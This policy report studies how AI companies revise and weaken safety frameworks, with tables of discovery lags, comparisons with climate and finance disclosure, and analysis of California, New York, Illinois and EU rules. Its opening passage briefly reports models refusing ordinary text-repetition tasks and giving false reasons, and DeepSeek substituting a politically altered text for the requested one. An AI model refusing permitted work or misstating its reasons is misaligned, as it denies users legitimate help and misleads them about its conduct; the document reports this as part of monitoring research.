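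GPT-4.1 had not refused the article "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests, but it refused it 75 times out of 100 in the reruns, so a single test can easily miss a refusal. The reruns also took place after the increase, so they don't measure how often GPT-4.1 would have refused these articles before. The researchers reasonably conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but 100 runs from August would have made the case much stronger.

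The reasons models give for refusing are not much help. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. One described an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long to repeat, although the model repeated longer texts more than 380 times in the data.

AI Watchman has some of the same weaknesses as a program that monitors web pages. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases. The system also doesn't count disguised refusals. DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead produced one calling the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offers a summary instead of refusing outright, so some of its improvement over GPT-4.1 may be a change in how it refuses.

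Testing DeepSeek and both OpenAI models weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees to the companies. Repeating every prompt 100 times, as the researchers did for a few articles, would raise that to more than $1 million.

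## Measuring whether revisions get less attention than launches

If the press covers a safety commitment at launch but few people notice when the company later weakens it, the company keeps most of the credit. This *attention gap* is plausible, but no published study has measured it for AI commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest, but it measures how much companies disclose about their revisions, not how much the press covers them. Testing the claim requires measuring how much coverage a weakening gets and how long people take to notice it.

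### The coverage ratio

The first measure compares press coverage of a commitment's launch with coverage of its weakening:

*coverage ratio* = articles on the launch ÷ articles on the weakening

Coverage can be compared by dividing the number of articles about a commitment's launch by the number about its later weakening. Both counts have to come from the same outlets over the same number of days. A ratio above 1 means the launch got more coverage. In a hypothetical case, if 20 outlets publish a total of 12 articles about the launch in the two weeks after it and 4 about the weakening in the two weeks after that change, the ratio is 3.

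There are no reliable counts for the AI cases, and choices about how to compare coverage could change the answer. Outlets write much more about AI than they did in 2018 or 2023, so one choice is whether to compare numbers of articles or shares of AI coverage. Suppose the 20 outlets published 400 articles on AI in the fortnight after the launch and 1,600 in the fortnight after the weakening. If 12 of the first group covered the launch and 4 of the second covered the weakening, the raw ratio is 3. But those articles are 3% and 0.25% of AI coverage, so the ratio of the shares is 12. The raw ratio is better for estimating how many articles a reader might have come across, and the ratio of shares is better for estimating how important editors thought each event was.

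The length of the counting period also matters, because counting coverage for only two weeks after a revision would miss two stories from July 2026. Axios covered the retreat from pause commitments about 15 months after OpenAI added its clause about rivals, because the Future of Life Institute had just published its review. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an 83-word item on a public radio website, said companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.

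A framework also contains dozens of promises, and articles about its launch mention only a few. If no reporter wrote in 2023 about OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models, a lack of coverage when it was removed in 2025 would not show that attention had fallen. A fair comparison would count only articles that mention the specific promise. For many technical clauses, both counts would probably be zero, and the ratio between them would be undefined.

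### How long the known cases took to surface

The discovery lag is the time between an edit and the first public report of it. The table covers the main cases from the earlier sections and adds one that Zhu found.

| Change | Date of change | First known report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's announcement | None |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's policy and interviews | None |
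| Google deletes its list of banned applications | 4 February 2025 | Bloomberg, same day | Probably hours |
| OpenAI narrows its tests of fine-tuned models | 15 April 2025 | Steven Adler | Within a day |
| OpenAI deletes its ban on military use | 10 January 2024 | The Intercept, 12 January 2024 | 2 days |
| Anthropic narrows its rule on insider theft | 14 May 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt, 23 May 2025 | 9 days |
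| OpenAI drops "safely" from its mission on the tax form | 17 November 2025 | Willison, 13 February 2026 | 88 days |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4 tests early | 15 October 2024 | Obsolete, May 2025 | About 7 months |
| Meta narrows the scope of its framework | By 28 March 2025 | Zhu, September 2026 | At least 17 months |
| Anthropic removes its White House pledge | Unknown | The Midas Project, by 6 March 2025 | At most about 4 months |
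| OpenAI stops showing its governing documents on request | Unknown | WIRED, 2024 | Unknown |

The true lags could be shorter, because somebody may have noticed any of these changes before the first known report. The Information wrote that OpenAI's military edit "mostly went unnoticed" until The Intercept's story, so someone may have spotted it earlier. A forum reader had already complained in October 2024 about a change related to the ASL-4 promise. The 88 days for the tax form also include time before the public could read it, because they run from the day Altman signed it.

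Meta's case has the longest lag. The company replaced its framework with a changed file but kept the version number, 1.1, so readers who had already downloaded that version had no reason to download it again. The original covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that would only match them.

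### What companies leave out of their own accounts

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions in the sample.

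In the other eight revisions, the companies failed to identify 252 of 392 significant changes, or 64%. The 252 include changes where a company named the general subject without saying how the promise had changed. If those count as disclosed, the share falls to 30%.

On the stricter count, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the more lenient count, they failed to identify 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies therefore seem to mention the subject of a commitment about as often when they weaken it as when they strengthen it, but they are less likely to make the change clear when they weaken it.

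These figures depend a good deal on judgement. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases, so no second person coded the changes. The test comparing weakenings with strengthenings also treats every change as independent, even though the same people presumably wrote each company's account. But the difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which makes it harder to dismiss.

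A reporter who relied on the companies' summaries would miss most of these changes. We can't infer from this how often reporters rely on those summaries, and reporters spotted Google's deleted list without the company's help.

### A closer measurement, from climate targets

Researchers have come much closer to measuring a coverage ratio for corporate climate promises. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Some met their targets and others missed them, but almost a third stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome.

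| Event | Companies | Companies with media coverage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced a target | 1,041 | 89 | 8.5% |
| Met it | 633 | 48 | 7.6% |
| Missed it | 88 | 3 | 3.4% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 408 companies whose targets failed or disappeared, the media reported this for only 3 (0.7%). Announcements of targets were about 12 times as likely to get coverage as these outcomes. Companies' environmental ratings improved after they announced targets but did not fall significantly when they missed them.

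The three companies whose missed targets made the news (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan) had all admitted missing them in their sustainability reports. Of the 78 reports the researchers found from companies that missed targets, only 26 included such an admission. The press seems to have relied on companies to disclose missed targets, so a company that did so ran a greater risk of bad publicity than one that stopped mentioning its target.

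A target that disappears is the nearest equivalent to a quiet revision, but the match is imperfect because some companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. Still, Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63% of those with targets for absolute emissions would have missed them.

The gap is probably smaller for AI, because a handful of AI companies get constant scrutiny, while the climate sample includes hundreds of companies that few reporters follow. But climate targets have a date on which reporters can ask about them, and most AI commitments don't.

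The climate research also shows how much a count depends on the search, so anyone counting AI coverage should publish the search terms and the list of outlets. In a summary of the working paper version of *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang reported 14 news articles about targets that companies had met. In the published version, they found coverage of 48 such companies. The number of missed targets in the news was three both times.

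### Changed wording that investors miss

Investors often seem to overlook changes in the wording of company reports, which can lose them money. In *Lazy Prices* (2018), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's report from a year earlier and scored how similar the texts were. They then simulated a portfolio that bought shares in the companies that had changed their wording least and bet against those that had changed it most.

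The portfolio earned up to 7% a year more than standard measures of risk would predict. For changes in the section on business risks, the figure was over 22%. If investors had understood the changes when the reports came out, share prices should have moved then, but on average they did not. The losses came over the following months, as the bad news arrived in other ways.

In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter changed a warning about one of its drug pumps from possible "additional charges" to possible "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price hardly reacted. About two months later, the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling this one. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

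Similarly, Anthropic's change to its promise on ASL-4 tests became a public dispute only when the company released a model that the old promise would have covered.

Cohen and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when more investors downloaded the old and new reports together, and that investors did better when the text made the comparison, with phrases such as "compared to last year". Investors who download both reports may be more careful in general. Still, this is some evidence that a redline or a changelog that quotes the old wording would also help readers of AI documents.

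The method would work less well on those documents. One of its four similarity scores, the Jaccard score, can show that a company has rewritten a long report, but it can miss a change to a single verb that weakens a promise. The score divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, so they score 0.83. If a company changed only "will" to "may" in one promise, and both words appeared elsewhere in both versions, the score would be 1, the same as for identical texts.

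### News released on a Friday

People often suspect companies of releasing bad news on Fridays, when it will get less attention. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, tested whether investors react less on Fridays. They compared how share prices moved after very good and very bad earnings surprises, using 143,583 quarterly earnings announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, including 8,166 made on a Friday.

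The immediate reaction was 15% smaller on Fridays, and the delayed reaction was 70% larger. Trading volume around Friday announcements was 8% lower. Investors did take in the Friday news, but more slowly.

Companies that announce on Fridays may differ from other companies, and DellaVigna and Pollet acknowledge that they could not fully control for this. Later research found that companies that have announced on a Friday evening also get a weaker reaction when they announce on other weekdays, so part of the effect may come from the companies rather than the day.

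AI companies don't seem to use Friday releases much to avoid attention for their revisions. Every exactly dated change in the table of lags fell on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Google did publish version 3.1 of its safety framework on a Friday, 17 April 2026, without a press release, but it had also launched the first version on a Friday, in May 2024.

### Who reads the terms

Ordinary customers rarely read online terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Fortune (2016) reported another study, in which 74% of participants skipped the privacy policy and 98% missed "gotcha" clauses in the terms of service.

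Both studies looked at people seeing a set of terms for the first time. They do not show how many people read terms that have changed, which is the relevant number for a revised usage policy. That number is presumably no higher, because a returning customer would have to remember or find the old text to see what was different.

Customers may not hear about a change. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) examined how YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok told US users about policy changes in late 2025. In 7 of its 14 examples, including YouTube's removal of colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances, the platform gave no notice outside the policy itself. The researchers chose the examples to show a range of practices, so half is not an estimate of how often platforms give no notice.

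Bakos and colleagues tested an old argument in law and economics that a few careful buyers are enough to keep sellers honest. They found that too few software buyers read the license terms for this to work. It may work better for AI companies' documents, because one expert reader can alert everyone else, as Adler did about OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models.

### The changes nobody has found

The table of lags contains only changes that someone noticed, so it leaves out the ones that attracted the least attention and makes discovery look faster than it is. Seven of the quiet revisions in the table have lags that are at least roughly known, and the median is Anthropic's 9 days. If there were four more that nobody had found, the median of all eleven would be about seven months.

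Four is probably far too low. In safety frameworks alone, Zhu counted 230 commitments that companies had weakened, removed or moved to another document. Most of these changes have probably never had their own news story or even their own forum post.

Selection bias also distorts the coverage ratio. Some weakenings are known only because the press covered them, so the known cases overstate how much coverage a typical weakening gets. A study based on those cases could miss even a large attention gap.

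A better study would start from complete version histories, as Zhu did. Researchers could randomly pick, say, 50 of the 230 weakenings, along with some strengthenings, and search for the first public mention of each before Zhu's paper. If they found none, they would record the lag as "at least" the time since the edit instead of dropping the case. Zhu has published the documents and the coding, so the study would take a few weeks of searching and require no new tracking. The sample would still leave out usage policies and mission statements, which Zhu did not collect.

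### Why some changes make headlines

Some retreats may have received more coverage than the original promises. Google's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026 are the most likely examples. The case is stronger for Anthropic, which was much less well known when it published its first policy in 2023. Google announced its principles in 2018 during a widely reported staff revolt, so coverage of its retreat is less likely to have exceeded coverage of the launch.

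Even a ratio below 1 would need careful interpretation, because Anthropic's rewrite came out on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, when reporters were already writing about the company. One way to adjust for this would be to compare coverage of each event with coverage of the company's other announcements in the same month. If everything Anthropic did in February 2026 got ten times the coverage it would have had in 2023, a rewrite with twice the launch's coverage was a relatively minor story.

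On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of banned applications and weakened the promise in its safety framework to put development on hold. News outlets reported the first change within hours. The second seems to have attracted far less coverage, though nobody has counted. The comparison is useful because the same company made both changes on the same day, so neither the company nor the date explains the difference.

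The deleted list was easier to report because readers could understand it without knowing Google's other policies. A reporter explaining the change to the framework would first have had to describe capability thresholds and early-warning tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has weakened a commitment or adapted it to what it has learned. A reporter who spots a technical change may therefore not know whether it is newsworthy.

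Research on consumer contracts suggests that the company matters too. Taylor's *Consumer-Driven Changes to Online Form Contracts* uses case studies to examine when public anger forces a company to back down over its terms, as Facebook did in 2009. The best predictors of a reversal included the company's size and age, the type of term, and whether the term was new or had recently changed. By these criteria, OpenAI's ban on military use was an ideal target for public anger, while a clause in the framework of the South Korean company Naver was a poor one.

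Changes to who makes decisions may be the easiest to overlook. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 78% of their changes to governance, compared with 46% of changes to the risks they test for. Google's removal of three internal councils' names is typical. The change didn't involve a ban that could be quoted or harm anyone in an obvious way, and the names would have meant nothing to most readers.

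A third party can make revisions to safety commitments easier to report by grouping them together. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did this when they described four companies' retreats as "moving the goalposts".

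## What the law requires when a safety document changes

Journalists and trackers miss many revisions, but a few laws now require companies to disclose some of them. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers that materially change their safety frameworks to publish the new text and explain the change. New York will start requiring this on 1 January 2027 and Illinois a year later. All three states still let companies weaken their commitments.

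### The 30-day rule in three states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the modified version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

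A *catastrophic risk* is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. It has to arise in one of three ways:

- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escapes the control of its developer or user.

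The legislature did not define "material", but it required companies to describe how they update their frameworks, including any criteria that trigger an update. Each company therefore makes the first judgement about which changes are material. The state's Attorney General can disagree, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed an amended law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same 30-day rule, but it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may also require companies to send it their frameworks,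 which would give a regulator its own dated copies of each version.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor must check compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the 30-day rule, and report any material deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. To do this properly, an auditor will have to compare versions of the framework and decide which changes were material. Volunteers and journalists do that work now. But the auditor only has to say whether the company complied, so a company that weakened its framework and published the change properly would pass the audit.

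### The European changelog

The EU asks for more, but only from companies that sign its code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

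A signatory must include a changelog with every update to its framework, material or not. The changelog must describe "how and why" the framework changed and give a version number and date. The company must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update. These provisions give the regulator access to the changelog but do not require the company to publish it.

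Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Each assessment must list any instances where the company did not follow its framework and explain why. A company that broke a rule and then removed it would therefore still have to record the breach.

The code comes closest to forbidding companies from weakening their frameworks, because signatories promise to keep them "at least state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a safeguard its competitors still used might fail that test. If they all dropped it, each could argue that the state of the art had changed. This worry is realistic, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading companies had retreated from their pause commitments.

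| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Commission enforcement of the AI Act's rules from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
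| Changes covered | "Material" ones, undefined | Same | Same | Every update |
| Disclosure | New text and justification, published within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog; AI Office access within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
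| Weakening forbidden? | No | No | No | Only if the framework falls below the state of the art |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Gallagher doubts that $1 million deters a company like Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of $20 billion would be $600 million.

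### What companies can still leave out

California's lawmakers deliberately left the content of frameworks to the companies. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called the bill "light-touch" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for safety plans. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who says this is arguably a strength because AI changes too fast for legislators to know the best rules. This approach also allows a company to lower its own standard and then comply with the lower one.

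The 30-day rule does not require a company to keep the old version online, mark the differences or list the promises it has removed. Justifying a change without describing it is hard, but a company might try to do so with a general statement about making its framework clearer. The state laws also set no test for whether a justification is good enough.

The deadline leaves another gap, because a company could adopt a weaker rule on the first of the month, release a model under it on the tenth and publish the change on the thirtieth. The Attorney General might argue that the old published framework still applied on the tenth, because a company must both publish its framework and comply with it. SB 53 does not settle the point. Anthropic's update clause was stricter, since it required publication before a change took effect.

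The table below shows how the 30-day rule would have applied to earlier revisions if it had been in force at the time and each framework had been the one the law required.

| Revision | Would the rule apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta stops covering models that only match the most advanced ones | Very probably | The change affects which models get safeguards |
| OpenAI narrows its tests of fine-tuned models | Probably | The change affects how the company measures dangerous capabilities |
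| Anthropic narrows its rule on insider theft | Probably | Frameworks must cover theft of unreleased model weights by "internal or external parties" |
| Google removes the names of three councils | Debatable | Frameworks must cover governance, but Google had named the councils only as examples |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Possibly not | Persuasion is not one of the three routes to a catastrophic risk |
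| OpenAI and Google drop their military bans | No | The bans were in a usage policy and a statement of principles |

The rule would have made the biggest difference for Meta, since nobody is known to have reported its change for at least 17 months. OpenAI published its new framework in 2025, but the rule would also have required it to justify any material change to its tests of fine-tuned models. Anthropic had already given reasons for its change regarding insiders, so it would have had little more to do.

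SB 53 also leaves most military use unregulated. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

Usage policies, principles and mission statements mostly fall outside the new state laws, but older consumer law might apply to some of them. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, that seems to describe the problem exactly. In the rest of the title, the agency warned that a company that quietly changes its terms of service might be treating customers unfairly or deceiving them.

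The FTC's post was about customer data. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes its central warning, that a company might break the law if it starts sharing people's data or using it to train AI and tells customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. As a precedent, the FTC cited its case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The agency had accused Gateway of changing its privacy policy, without notice or consent, so that it could share customers' information with third parties. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) also treats the post as guidance on privacy policies.

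The FTC's power over deceptive business practices extends beyond privacy, so the agency could in principle apply the same reasoning to a safety pledge. Its strongest case would be against a company that advertised a safety promise to win customers, quietly dropped it and let them go on believing it. A company that openly ended a promise for future models would be much harder to accuse of deception.

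The comparison with Gateway is also imperfect. Its customers had already handed over their information when the company changed the terms, so they could not protect themselves by leaving. Chatbot users have not usually given up anything comparable in return for a promise about safety testing. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' choices, which would be difficult for a footnote about insider theft. Most of the people hurt by a catastrophic misuse would not be the company's customers.

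Of the revisions in the earlier sections, Anthropic's change to how it trains on users' conversations is closest to what the FTC had in mind. But Anthropic told its users about the change, so the FTC's warning about surreptitious amendments doesn't fit it well.

The FTC also seems unlikely to test a broader theory soon. The law firm Proskauer says the agency in 2026 has "a more restrained conception" of its authority. Gizmodo reports that in March 2025 the FTC deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most of them written under its previous leadership and critical of large technology and AI companies. In 2024, VentureBeat already thought the warning about quiet changes had come late.

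### Two documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can also limit what the new laws cover by writing a separate document for regulators. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework designed to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

Gallagher calls this a "dual-track system". She describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the older policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. On her reading, Anthropic put its detailed promises where the law could not enforce them and gave the state a vaguer document. She thinks this choice looks worse because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. She also worries that outside audits would achieve little, because they would check Anthropic against rules it had designed to be easy to follow.

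If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic did not have to publish a reason for dropping its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but it explained the change anyway.

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI presented it as a supplement that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The company says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly describes its compliance framework as a separate document for meeting SB 53 and other regulations.

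There is a reasonable case for having two documents. A company that risks a fine for every missed detail has a reason to include fewer details, so a voluntary document makes it easier to set ambitious goals. With two documents, a company can also respond to different regulators' requests without rewriting its whole safety policy each time. The drawback is that readers may think the better-known promises are legally binding when the company regards them as voluntary.

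A compliance document can also cover something the company has dropped from its voluntary one. OpenAI's new framework includes "harmful manipulation", although the company had stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. SB 53 doesn't require companies to cover manipulation, so OpenAI presumably added it because of the EU code. Persuasion and manipulation overlap only partly, since a model can persuade people without manipulating them, but the addition suggests regulation sometimes restores part of what a company has removed.

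SB 53 might also apply to a company's first document even if the company has published a second one. The law defines a framework by what it contains, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's and OpenAI's older documents both seem to fit. The Attorney General could argue that a material change to either document needs a published justification. The companies could reply that the law requires only one framework and that they have made clear which one.

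SB 53 also covers the voluntary documents, because it forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements, in any setting, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic told the public that it was following a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy after secretly abandoning it, the state could sue. But the ban would not force Anthropic to announce that it had deleted the safeguard.

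### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. This was the first known attempt to use the law against a company.

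OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It stood by its reading that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in indirect tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

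The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore could not rule the ability out, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it first.

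OpenAI's defence holds only if the framework means what the company says it meant. SB 53 protects statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which could help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public about its compliance. That protection does not cover the separate offence of failing to follow the framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading would not by itself be a defence, though it might reduce the penalty.

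OpenAI also explained its reading of the rule in the safety report it released with the model, saying it was clarifying the rule's intent. If the old wording required the safeguards, that explanation narrowed a duty and was arguably a material modification. OpenAI would then have had to publish a modified framework with a justification, and to make the change before the release to avoid breaking the old rule.

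Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt any safety plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it follows the current plan and tells the truth about it. He is right that this standard is low, and it gives companies an incentive to relax a rule before it becomes inconvenient. It also encourages vague promises, since a company is less likely to break a rule that can mean several things.

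California's Attorney General has not publicly settled the question. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher discussed the same dispute after 20 March and mentioned no investigation or penalty. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

Employees may be better placed than outsiders to bring evidence, because an outsider comparing web pages cannot discover an unpublished change. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their company has violated the law and report it to the Attorney General. These employees could use this protection to report that managers had adopted a weaker framework and failed to publish it within 30 days.

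### The December agreement on auditors

In December 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The agreement added dates to a voluntary accord from September:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
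|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal group to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls, and try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance |

None of these commitments mentions changes to safety frameworks, so the companies did not agree to send revised frameworks to their auditors, publish a list of changes or seek approval before weakening a promise. An auditor might still compare versions as part of a wider review, but the agreement sets no date for finishing the audits. Illinois will require an auditor to check compliance with the 30-day rule, but the first of those audits is more than a year away.

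The state rules could also disappear before then. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law and Congress has chosen to pre-empt it. If Congress followed the recommendation, companies in the United States could again revise their frameworks without giving the public a reason.
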